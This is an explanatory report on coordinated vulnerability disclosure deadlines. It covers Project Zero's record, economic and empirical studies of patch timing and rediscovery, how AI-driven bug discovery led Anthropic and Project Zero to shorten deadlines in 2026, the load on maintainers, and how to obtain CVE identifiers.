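In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial called Reporting Transparency, in which it publishes a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice gives the supplier or open-source project, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. Google Big Sleep, a project with Google DeepMind that uses AI to find flaws, joined the trial.

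The reason was a delay that Willis calls the upstream patch gap, the time between an upstream supplier finishing a fix and downstream suppliers adding it to their products. Project Zero had been studying chips and the driver software that controls them. A phone maker may take months to adopt a chip maker's fix, and its customers remain exposed during that time even though the chip maker met the deadline.

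Project Zero generally declines to warn downstream suppliers privately because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A public notice avoids the need to choose recipients but contains much less information. A robot manufacturer would learn that a component it uses has an unfixed flaw and when the details are due. It could reserve staff for an update and ask the upstream supplier for news, but could not start on the repair.

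Attackers can read the notice too. In 2000 rain forest puppy warned that announcing a problem without its details was futile, because other researchers would then be likely to find it, and some might not follow the policy. Willis replies that any moderately complex product has flaws, so saying that one exists does not help anyone find it. This is convincing for an operating system with millions of lines of code, but less so for a small library, where naming the product narrows the search considerably.

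Suppliers with nobody downstream gain little from the policy and may get unwelcome attention. Willis acknowledged this, but said these suppliers now accounted for a minority of Project Zero's reports and that one rule for everyone was worth the inconvenience.

### An economist's deadline

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) treats the length of the deadline as an economic problem. In its model, a social planner, who stands for a body such as CERT/CC acting in the public interest, first chooses how long to keep the flaw private. The supplier then chooses when to release its patch.

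Let T be the planner's deadline and t the day on which the supplier releases the patch. C(t) is the cost of writing the patch, which falls as t gets longer because rushed work is expensive. L(t, T) is what users lose to attacks. Those losses grow slowly while the flaw is private, since a few attackers may find it anyway, and quickly if it becomes public without a patch. In simplified form:

- The planner wants to minimise C(t) + L(t, T).
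- The supplier wants to minimise C(t) + kL(t, T), where k is a fraction between 0 and 1.

The supplier bears a fraction k of users' losses, through lost sales or damage to its reputation. Because k is less than 1, a supplier left alone releases its patch later than would be best for society as a whole. The planner cannot order the supplier to release it sooner, but can shorten T, which increases the supplier's losses from a late patch.

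As a hypothetical example, suppose a patch written in t days costs 3,600/t units, and users lose 1 unit a day while the flaw is private and 10 a day if it is public and unpatched. Suppose also that the supplier bears a quarter of those losses and every user installs the patch immediately.

| Deadline | Supplier releases patch | Patching cost | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | 30 | 120 | 150 |
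| 90 days | Day 90 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 20 days | Day 38 | 95 | 199 | 294 |

With these numbers, 60 days is the best deadline, and 90 is still better than none. A 20-day deadline makes the supplier work faster, but missing the date is still cheaper for the supplier than meeting it. Users are then exposed to a public flaw for 18 days, and the total is nearly twice as high as with no deadline. A slightly long deadline does little damage by comparison. That favours a longer deadline when a finder doesn't know how quickly a supplier can patch, unless there is reason to think attackers already know about the flaw.

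Arora and his colleagues show that a longer deadline, which gives the supplier time for a better patch, doesn't always improve matters, even if users install better patches more readily. They also consider workarounds. When some users can protect themselves without a patch, the planner can set a shorter deadline, although the users who can't may end up worse off.

Real finders lack the information the planner has. Nobody can measure users' losses from a flaw that is still secret. The costs also differ with every product, so the best deadline for a website would be wrong for an industrial robot. Finders aren't neutral either, because they get credit for publishing. The model shows why a deadline helps and how one can be too short, but not that 90 days is the right length.

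### How much disclosure speeds up patches

One part of the model, that publicity makes suppliers hurry, can be checked against records. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that catalogued flaws, to estimate the chance that a supplier would patch a flaw on a given day if it had not already done so. Disclosure multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. For example, publishing a flaw today would raise a 2% chance of a patch tomorrow to almost 5%.

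An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), found that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Suppliers also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, open-source projects patched faster than companies selling closed software, and flaws that CERT/CC did not handle took longer to patch. The last finding may mean that a coordinator's analysis and contacts are useful apart from any deadline.

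The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software research, used the team's data on flaws from 2001 to 2003 to plot how long public and private flaws went unpatched, and reported that the curve contradicted the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. However, finders may tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private, and suppliers may fix dangerous flaws first. Private flaws could then be patched sooner even if publicity does speed up repairs. The statistical model used by Arora and colleagues accounts for severity and the plot does not, so the published estimate is the better guide, though it would be more secure if the raw data showed the same effect.

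The study compares flaws that were already public with flaws that were not, whereas a deadline works mainly through the threat of publication while the flaw is still private. When a flaw is disclosed immediately, users get the patch 29 days sooner but are exposed until then to anyone who reads the report. A deadline is meant to get some of that speed without the exposure. The study gives reason to expect that this would work, but the size of the effect could be quite different, particularly since the data are more than 20 years old.

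### Project Zero's record

Project Zero usually describes a flaw as fixed "under deadline" if the patch arrived within 90 days or in the grace period. In its published figures, the share of flaws fixed under deadline was 97.7% in 2019 and 96.9% for all reports from February 2015 to July 2025. The share fixed within 90 days alone is lower.

| Reports counted | Number | Fixed by day 90 | Fixed in grace period | Later or not at all |
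|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed flaws, 2014 to February 2015 | 154 | 85% | No grace period | 15% |
| Fixed flaws reported 2019 to 2021 | 346 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| All counted flaws, February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 85% | 12% | 3% |

The share of flaws fixed within 90 days has stayed at about 85%, which suggests that about one supplier response in seven has needed more than 90 days throughout the decade. Most of the improvement in the headline figure comes from counting the extra 14 days. The flat share doesn't mean the deadline failed, because Google's researchers remember fixes taking over six months before 2014, and the products and flaws they study have changed.

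Google's first figures also overstated how often suppliers met the deadline. In February 2015 it reported that suppliers had fixed 95% of recent flaws on time, but it counted only the 73 flaws that it had reported and suppliers had fixed since 1 October. Only four and a half months had passed, so the count could not include any flaw that would take 200 days to fix.

Schoen (2022) found that suppliers' average time to fix reported flaws fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 54 days for 2020 and 52 days for 2021. The drop in 2020 seems to conflict with Willis's account of that year, in which patch schedules hardly changed. A change in the mix of suppliers probably explains some of the drop. Flaws in Apple and Microsoft products made up a much smaller part of the 2020 total, while Microsoft's own average rose slightly from 2019, from 85 to 87 days. Schoen warns that the numbers are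 small and that the researchers' choice of targets can affect them as much as suppliers' behaviour can.

Fix times varied more between suppliers than between years. Over the three years, Linux developers took 25 days on average, Google 44, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. Microsoft needed the grace period for 19% of its fixes, which Schoen attributes to its monthly update schedule. A patch that just misses one release has to wait for the next, so the schedule may affect fix times more than the difficulty of the repair does.

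Web browsers give a closer view because much of their code is public, which allowed Schoen to time the stages separately.

| Browser software | Report to public code fix | Code fix to release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 5 days | 25 days | 30 days |
| Firefox | 17 days | 21 days | 38 days |
| WebKit, used in Apple's Safari | 12 days | 61 days | 73 days |

Writing the fix took less than three weeks in every case. Testing the new version and getting it to users took most of the time, so a supplier that wants to meet a shorter deadline may gain more from releasing more often than from writing fixes faster. WebKit's 61 days were also dangerous because the fixed code was public during that time, and an attacker could study it while almost every user still had the old version.

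None of these averages describes what an unknown finder should expect. Schoen notes that Project Zero has a reputation for reliable reports and that suppliers know it will publish, so its reports may get faster treatment. The team acknowledges that some suppliers have put its reports ahead of those with no deadline. Part of the measured speed may therefore come from suppliers taking longer to fix flaws that other finders reported. Project Zero argues that everyone should set a deadline, so that suppliers have to rank flaws by the harm they could do. But if every finder set one, a short-staffed supplier would have more deadlines than it could meet.

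### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Keeping a flaw private protects users only while nobody else finds it. Project Zero says it regularly discovers that an attacker had already used a flaw it was reporting, but it gives no rate. Two studies from 2017 tried to estimate how often different people find the same flaw.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected for use against undisclosed flaws. In a typical year, someone else found and published about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 records of flaws in the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They estimated that a second party independently found 15% to 20% of the flaws within a year.

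The studies' estimates differ mainly because they looked at different flaws. The private group wanted exploits that would keep working for years, so it had good reason to prefer flaws that other people were unlikely to find. Herr and his colleagues studied popular open-source products that many researchers were examining at once, often for a reward. The RAND figure also includes a rediscovery only if it became public, so it leaves out attackers who found the same flaw and kept quiet. The other study counts duplicate reports, some of which may come from people running the same testing tool on the same code. The higher range is probably more relevant to a flaw in a popular AI library.

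An annual rate can be converted into a risk for a shorter embargo. If p is the chance of rediscovery in a year, and that chance is spread evenly over time, the chance within T days is:

1 − (1 − p)^(T/365)

The part in brackets is the chance that no one else finds a flaw within a year, and the exponent scales that chance to the length of the embargo.

| Annual rate | 30 days | 45 days | 90 days | 120 days |
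|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 15% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 7.1% |

For every 1,000 private flaws, cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 would prevent about 10 rediscoveries at the lowest estimated rate and about 35 at the highest. But suppliers took 61 days on average to fix the flaws in Schoen's data, so many would have become public before their patches were ready under a 30-day deadline, unless suppliers had worked much faster. On these older estimates, rediscovery alone is a weak argument for a very short deadline, and the stronger argument is that the deadline changes how fast suppliers work.

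The formula probably understates the risk in the first few months. Herr and his colleagues found that about 20% of the Android flaws were rediscovered within 90 days, nearly four times what an evenly spread annual rate of 20% would give. One likely reason is that finders often examine the same part of a product at the same time, after a new testing tool appears or someone publishes a similar flaw. The formula also leaves out attackers who found the flaw before the finder did. However, many rediscoveries are harmless, because the second finder may be another honest researcher who also reports the flaw.

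### Skill or luck

When a supplier has a patch ready before any attack begins, the coordination may have worked, or attackers may not have been interested. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, proposed distinguishing skill from luck by comparing the results of many cases with what chance alone would produce.

CERT/CC's model reduces the history of a flaw to six events: the supplier learns of it, a fix becomes ready, users install the fix, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and attacks begin. Some orders are impossible, since nobody can install a fix that does not exist. The model also assumes that a public exploit immediately makes the flaw public, and that the supplier learns of a public flaw at once. *Reasoning over Possible Histories* lists the 70 orders that remain. To represent pure luck, it treats every possible next event as equally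 likely at each step.

| Good outcome | How often luck produces it |
|---|---|
| The supplier knows before attacks begin | 75% |
| A fix is ready before attacks begin | 37.5% |
| The supplier knows before the public does | 33.3% |
| A fix is ready before the public knows | 11.1% |
| Users have installed the fix before the public knows | 3.7% |

The last figure is the chance that users are protected before the public knows about the flaw. This requires the supplier to learn of the flaw, finish a fix and see it installed before either the flaw or an exploit becomes public. At each of these three stages, one event helps and two would prevent success, so the chance of success is one in three, regardless of when attacks begin. The chance of succeeding at all three stages is therefore 1/27, or 3.7%.

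Skill is the part of the result that luck does not explain. Householder and Spring calculate it by subtracting the rate expected from luck from the observed rate, then dividing by the largest possible improvement over luck. If suppliers knew about a vulnerability before attacks began in 80% of cases, and luck would produce 75%, the score would be (80 − 75)/(100 − 75), or only 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Project Zero had a fix available before publication in 96.9% of cases, which scores about 0.97 because luck would produce that outcome only 11.1% of the time.

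That high score should be interpreted carefully because Project Zero decides when to publish. A finder who always waited for the patch would score a perfect 1 even if every patch took five years. Attacks that began before a fix was ready would be counted separately. A fair comparison of two deadlines has to include both the score and these early attacks, which are hard to count while the flaw is secret.

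The assumption of equal chances is also crude. An attacker may need an afternoon to copy a public exploit, while a hospital may need months to install an update, but the model gives both events the same chance of coming next. It records only the order of events, so a patch released an hour before an attack counts as much as one released three months before it. Finders could use the method to check whether results improved after they changed a deadline, if they recorded dates for enough flaws before and after the change.

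## How AI discovery is shortening the deadlines

In November 2026 Google Project Zero and Anthropic announced, three days apart, that they would shorten their 90-day deadlines. Both argued that AI has made flaws easier to find, so an unpatched flaw is less likely to stay secret for three months. The change comes when suppliers already have more reports than they can handle, many of them from AI tools.

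### The new policies

| Finder | Applies | Disclosure deadline | Full details if there is a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To reports made before 1 January 2027 | 90 days | 45 days after the patch |
| Anthropic | To reports made from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | 30 days after the patch |
| Project Zero | From 13 November 2026 | 90 days | On the deadline |
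| Project Zero | From 2 February 2027 | 60 days | On the deadline |
| Project Zero | From 3 January 2028 | 30 days | On the deadline |
| OpenAI | Since 2025 | None | Usually when the supplier agrees |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a supplier that is making progress ask for 14 more days, for a total of 44 days for a serious flaw. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days, with up to seven more on request. If the supplier does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the flaw to a coordinator, and the original deadline still applies. Anthropic previously waited 30 days before going to a coordinator.

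Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) allows longer deadlines for some flaws, including those in software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and those that require a change to a technical standard. In those cases the company will agree a timetable with the supplier.

Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, which could change many deadlines under the new policy. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. If reports in 2027 are similar, using the maintainers' ratings would move about 40 in every 100 from the 30-day deadline to the 45-day one. A supplier that wants more time also has a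 reason to rate a flaw as medium.

Project Zero does not consider severity when setting deadlines. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. The team has also dropped the 14-day grace period and the 30-day patch-adoption period. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. It will still track whether suppliers have fixed the flaws but will publish on the deadline either way.

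Three standing exceptions apply. Google's separate policy covers flaws that attackers are already using, Project Zero may publish early if someone else has made the details public, and it will publish early if the supplier asks. It will also continue to make rare exceptions for cases like Spectre and Meltdown. Silvanovich does not say whether reports already open on 2 February 2027 will keep their 90 days, so a supplier with an open report would need to ask.

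The two companies' policies give users different amounts of time to install a patch. This table shows when the details of a high-severity flaw would become public.

| Supplier releases a patch | Anthropic, from January 2027 | Project Zero, 60 days | Project Zero, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 28 | Day 58 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Never | Day 30, or 44 with an extension | Day 60 | Day 30 |

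If a patch comes out on day 28, Anthropic's policy would give users 30 days to install it before the details are published, but Project Zero's policy from 2028 would give them only two. Silvanovich considers the extra time worthless because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, and thinks it gives people "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic still sees some value in withholding the details, which makes sense if some attackers lack the skill or tools to analyse a patch.

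OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for disclosure. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), which introduced the company's policy, explained that its models would find more complex flaws, which might take longer to resolve. Under the *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI normally publishes only with the supplier's consent. It can publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the supplier is unresponsive or not diligent enough, or if OpenAI thinks the public interest requires it. It may also tell CISA or another coordinator without consent. This gives suppliers flexibility, but they cannot know when OpenAI will decide to publish without their consent, and users have no date by which they can expect to learn of a flaw.

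### Can a flaw still stay secret for 90 days?

Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argued in May 2026 that the 90-day deadline was dead. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, he thinks it depended on four assumptions that no longer hold: the person who finds a flaw is probably the only one who knows about it, anyone else who finds it will be slow to act, the supplier has a comfortable head start, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit.

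Anand argues against the first two with the example of a flaw that let shoppers at an online store complete purchases without paying. When he reported it in April, he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks, and he asks how many others found it and kept quiet. However, many people look for ways to cheat a checkout page, so the case is weak evidence of how often different people find the same subtle error deep in an operating system.

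A better example is a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites. The security company Calif found the flaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that another company, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) instead lists Wiz among the organisations that verified Calif's discovery. If OpenAI's account is right, two teams found the same flaw within a short time.

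Other evidence also suggests that rediscovery is common. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's records that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Ken Williams of Broadcom said that organisations may find a flaw themselves, then receive an outside report of it months later. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery, but neither it nor Google has published a rate. The best estimates are therefore still those from 2017, when researchers put the rate between about 6% and 20% a year. It is probably higher now, but nobody has shown by how much.

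In an experiment on the speed of attacks, Anand used a language model to turn a set of published security patches for React, a popular framework for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. Experienced specialists used to need days. His exploit could only crash the application, and he tested it on his own machine, so the experiment doesn't show that every patch can be turned into a break-in that quickly. But Anthropic has reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations, wrote working exploits at the first attempt in more than 83% of cases. Silvanovich treats zero time between patch and exploit as a reasonable, if imperfect, assumption.

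Anand's other examples are two flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. A team found the first, Copy Fail, with an AI scan that took about an hour, and published it in late April. Iranian attackers were using it within days. They had a public exploit, so the case shows how fast attackers use published details, not how fast they can analyse a patch.

The second flaw, Dirty Frag, is his best evidence against giving suppliers a head start. Its finder, Hyunwoo Kim, agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors, but someone else published details within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. The Decoder attributes the leak to independent discovery, but Kim had already submitted proposed patches in public, so the other party may have worked from those.

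The PHP flaws stayed private for much longer. OpenAI, PHP's maintainers and several security companies worked on them for two months before the patches came out on 21 October. Krazit reports that they kept the secret almost to the end, but the process broke down at release and many websites went offline as a precaution. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) describes a race to install the patches before attackers with AI tools could exploit the flaws. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since used the experience to draw up a five-stage plan in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

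Two months is longer than the 44 days Anthropic will normally allow for a critical flaw. A fixed date might have made the PHP team work faster, or it might have made the details public before the patches were ready. Anand's evidence suggests that keeping a flaw secret for long is risky, but it also weakens Project Zero's earlier argument that publishing an unpatched flaw does little to help attackers. A shorter deadline therefore helps users mainly if it makes suppliers patch faster, or if attackers already know about the flaw.

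### Who is told during the embargo

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. Partners at first had to keep their findings within the programme. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that Anthropic then let them share findings with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure norms.

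The change lets a bank warn another bank that uses the same vulnerable software, but it also raises the risk of leaks. Separately, critics objected that a few dozen large organisations were learning about flaws before everyone else. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, which slightly reduces that inequality.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

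By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws that its models found in 680 open-source projects. It knew of patches for 629 of these flaws, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
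| Reported in total | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. Anthropic gives them the findings that look most serious first, so the rest may be less reliable. The 94.2% also includes flaws someone had already reported and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is rarely reachable.

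The confirmation rate also doesn't apply to most of the reports maintainers received. Anthropic sent 63% of them directly, without the same independent check, and warns that these may contain false positives. About 4,100 confirmed findings are not among the reports sent after review. Some are duplicates, but Anthropic says it is holding back many real flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. These flaws have no disclosure deadline yet, because the countdown starts when a flaw is reported.

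The 629 patches are a minimum, because some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory and Anthropic has to look for those fixes itself. Many of the unpatched reports were also recent and still inside their 90 days, so the 12% figure is not the share that maintainers will eventually fix. Even when the original project has a patch, users may not have installed it.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for 22 May. These figures from earlier in the year help distinguish slow repairs from recent reports.

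| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By November, maintainers had patched more than six times as many flaws, but the backlog had tripled. All the May reports had passed their 90 days by late August. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in the May reports, about 60% of those reports would still have had no known patch in November. The real share needing a patch is smaller, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals and 1,129 of the May reports went out unreviewed, but recent reports still cannot explain the whole backlog.

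Anthropic also did not always enforce its own deadline. On 16 November it said that some critical and high-severity flaws were still unpublished after their 90 days, and gave the maintainers another 30. Suppliers will take the 30-day deadline more seriously if Anthropic publishes on time from January, although there is a good case for leniency towards overloaded volunteers.

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that critical and high-severity flaws took two weeks on average to patch. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such flaws reported by then. The average doesn't show that most such flaws can be patched within a 30-day deadline, because it leaves out the slow repairs that were still unfinished. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: the reports were recent, its count missed some fixes, and its reports were adding to the workload of already overloaded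 maintainers.

### What the ledger can prove

Outsiders cannot check flaws that are still secret, so Anthropic publishes a ledger of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a document. Even a tiny change to the document produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the document from its hash. For each finding, Anthropic creates a file with the project, the flaw's location, its severity and the steps to reproduce it, then publishes the file's hash. When the embargo ends, Anthropic publishes the file, and anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

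A match between a finding and its published hash proves that Anthropic has not changed the finding since it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real or that Anthropic found it on the date given. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check a match. According to the dashboard, the "date committed" comes from the company's own records and may be earlier than the day the hash appeared. An outsider can be sure only that the finding existed by the time someone saved a copy of the ledger. By November the ledger had 7,349 entries, including some that Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone.

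Garrity, whose company sells information about vulnerabilities, found that the published figures were inconsistent. In September the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. The ledger also had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones, which made Garrity doubt the high confirmation rate. But a withdrawn entry isn't necessarily a false finding, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to the finding gives it a new hash. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier also doubted the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. The ledger partly addresses this objection, but only for flaws whose embargo has ended.

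### The load on maintainers

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. They were also receiving a large number of poor reports from other people using AI tools. In the CVE Program's survey at the July forum, some participants said they were getting ten times as many reports as before. Obviously nonsensical reports were becoming rarer, but long, polished reports that were still wrong often took their place, and these took longer to reject.

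Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, said some vulnerability reports refer to files and functions that do not exist in the project. Stig Palmquist, who works with the Perl programming community, said the length of AI-written reports can hide a real flaw, and asked finders to send only what a maintainer needs to reproduce it. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation wanted companies that depend on open-source software to send patches and expert help, so that volunteers do not have to do all the repairs.

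Even a capable model with a careful operator can waste a maintainer's time. Mythos Preview produced five findings in curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of products. According to Garrity, who cites curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Five findings in one well-tested project are too few to contradict the 94.2% rate, but they show that a maintainer, who knows how the code is meant to work, may apply a stricter test than an outside firm.

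Anthropic promises to agree a pace with a project before sending it a large number of findings, unless attackers are already using the flaws, and it suggests a patch where it can. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). The new 30- and 45-day deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed. Without that exemption, a volunteer who signed up for the service could have faced a disclosure deadline for every false finding. OpenAI has a security engineer review each automated finding before sending it, which should reduce false reports but limits how many it can send.

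AI can also speed up repairs, at least where a company controls its own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the forum that about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no human changes, though people still reviewed them. Open-source volunteers can in principle use the same tools, but they have less time to review fixes, and maintainers who responded to a survey reported little reduction in manual work.

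### Is more volume more risk?

Some speakers at the forum doubted that the flood of reports was an emergency. In a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security said the CVE list is growing partly because people are better at finding and recording flaws, and that only a small fraction of them need urgent action. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence said that the number of published vulnerabilities is growing much faster than the number attackers use, and that defenders should look at what attackers do.

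This is useful advice for a company deciding which patches to install first. It doesn't help a maintainer much, because she has to read a report before she can tell it is unimportant. Hansen's comparison also describes attackers' past choices. Writing an exploit used to take skill and time, so attackers ignored most flaws. If models make exploits easier to write, attackers could start using flaws that were not worth the effort before. The evidence so far suggests that the length of the CVE list is no cause for alarm, but it can't rule out this shift.

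Ben Edwards, also of Empirical Security, looked for the effect of AI in the publication records of individual CVE Numbering Authorities. He saw signs of recent growth but warned against relying on anecdotes. A finding still has to pass human review before it becomes a CVE record, so a rise in discovery would appear in the CVE list only after a delay.

### When a supplier cannot ship in 30 days

A supplier that releases updates on a fixed schedule will struggle to meet a 30-day deadline even if its developers work quickly. Suppose it needs 20 days to write and test a fix, releases an update every 30 days, and receives reports at random times. The finished fix then waits up to 30 days for the next release.

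| Deadline | Chance of meeting it with monthly releases | With weekly releases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 33% | 100% |
| 44 days, with Anthropic's extension | 80% | 100% |
| 60 days | 100% | 100% |

Developers of web browsers and online services can often release updates weekly, but a robot maker that has to test each update for physical safety may not be able to. A robot maker that depends on an upstream library has to wait for the library's maintainers to patch it. If they release the patch on day 28, Project Zero's 30-day policy will leave the robot maker two days to adopt it, test it and send it to customers.

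Before setting its deadlines, Project Zero consulted the suppliers it reports to most often. They worried that a sudden change would make flaws public while they were still improving their processes. Some also expected that suppliers would prioritize Project Zero's reports over worse flaws reported by finders with longer deadlines, or that a supplier that could not meet the deadline would stop trying. Because of these concerns, Silvanovich chose to shorten the deadline in steps. Anthropic is moving from 90 days to 30 in one step for serious flaws, although it allows an extension and makes exceptions for hard-to-update software.

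A supplier can spend much of the allotted time checking a report before it begins any repair. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that overloaded suppliers may struggle to validate findings within the expected period. A supplier that expects to miss the deadline should tell the finder early and explain the delay. Anthropic may then grant an extension or agree to a longer timetable, but Project Zero will do so only in rare cases.

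The supplier can also offer a workaround, such as telling customers to disconnect a robot from the internet until new firmware is ready. Silvanovich urges every supplier, including hardware makers, to plan such measures, because an attacker who finds a flaw first will give no notice. For the same reason, a supplier that receives reports of one flaw from several finders must meet the shortest deadline.

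## Getting a CVE identifier and publishing the record

Shorter disclosure deadlines leave less time to arrange a CVE identifier before a flaw becomes public. A finder can publish without one, but scanning tools and government databases use the identifier to look up flaws, so many users will miss an advisory that lacks it. Most finders cannot issue an identifier themselves and have to ask the right organisation, following the CVE Program's revised rules (version 4.2.0, in effect since 25 August 2026).

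### How the program is organised

Each CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) publishes its scope, such as all of one company's products, or flaws its own researchers find in products that no other CNA covers. Several other bodies oversee the CNAs or handle flaws outside the CNAs' scopes.

| Body | What it does | Who has the role |
|---|---|---|
| CNA | Assigns identifiers and publishes records within its scope | Suppliers, researchers, coordinators and others |
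| Root | Brings in and oversees a group of CNAs | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among others |
| Top-Level Root | Oversees Roots | CISA and MITRE |
| CNA of last resort | Assigns identifiers when no other CNA will | MITRE and CISA, among others |
| Secretariat | Administers the program | MITRE |
| CVE Board | Approves the rules, makes the final decision on scope disputes and can remove a CNA | Members from industry, government and research |

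CISA is the CNA of last resort for industrial control systems and medical devices, so it may handle a flaw in a factory robot. MITRE covers most other products.

### Asking for an identifier

The finder starts with the program's public list of partners, which gives each CNA's scope and contact details. She must first ask the CNA whose scope fits best, often the supplier, because it has a right of first refusal. If the flaw is in a library that the supplier uses, a supplier that is a CNA must tell the library's maintainers and let them assign the identifier first if they are also a CNA. Many small AI projects are not CNAs, but those that keep their code on GitHub can request an identifier from GitHub, which is a CNA.

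If the flaw is already public, a CNA can refuse to assign an identifier by stating in advance that it does not assign them for such flaws, by replying within 72 hours that it will not, or by failing to reply within 72 hours. A Root must then decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root must have a CNA of last resort or another suitable CNA assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning about the refusal.

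Suppose a finder asks for a CVE identifier at 9 a.m. on Monday and hears nothing. If she tells the Root at 9 a.m. on Thursday, the identifier is due by 9 a.m. on Sunday. The Root's 72 hours start only when it learns of the refusal, so the identifier is delayed if she waits to tell it.

For private flaws, the rules require only that CNAs answer requests "in a timely manner", with no set number of days. If a CNA does not answer, the finder can complain to its Root. If the CNA agrees that there is a vulnerability but chooses not to assign an identifier, she can ask a CNA of last resort to assign one, or assign it herself if she is a CNA with a suitable scope. If the CNA denies that there is a vulnerability, she has to use the program's dispute procedure.

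A finder with an uncooperative supplier can therefore get a faster decision by making the flaw public, but doing so only to get an identifier would put users at risk for little benefit. She can make early publication less tempting by requesting the identifier in her first report, which leaves the whole embargo to settle any disagreement. If the disclosure deadline passes without an identifier, she can publish and then use the 72-hour process.

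The August revision also requires a CNA to offer a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that restrict assigning it or publishing the record. A company that takes requests only through a bug bounty with a secrecy clause could lose its right of first refusal.

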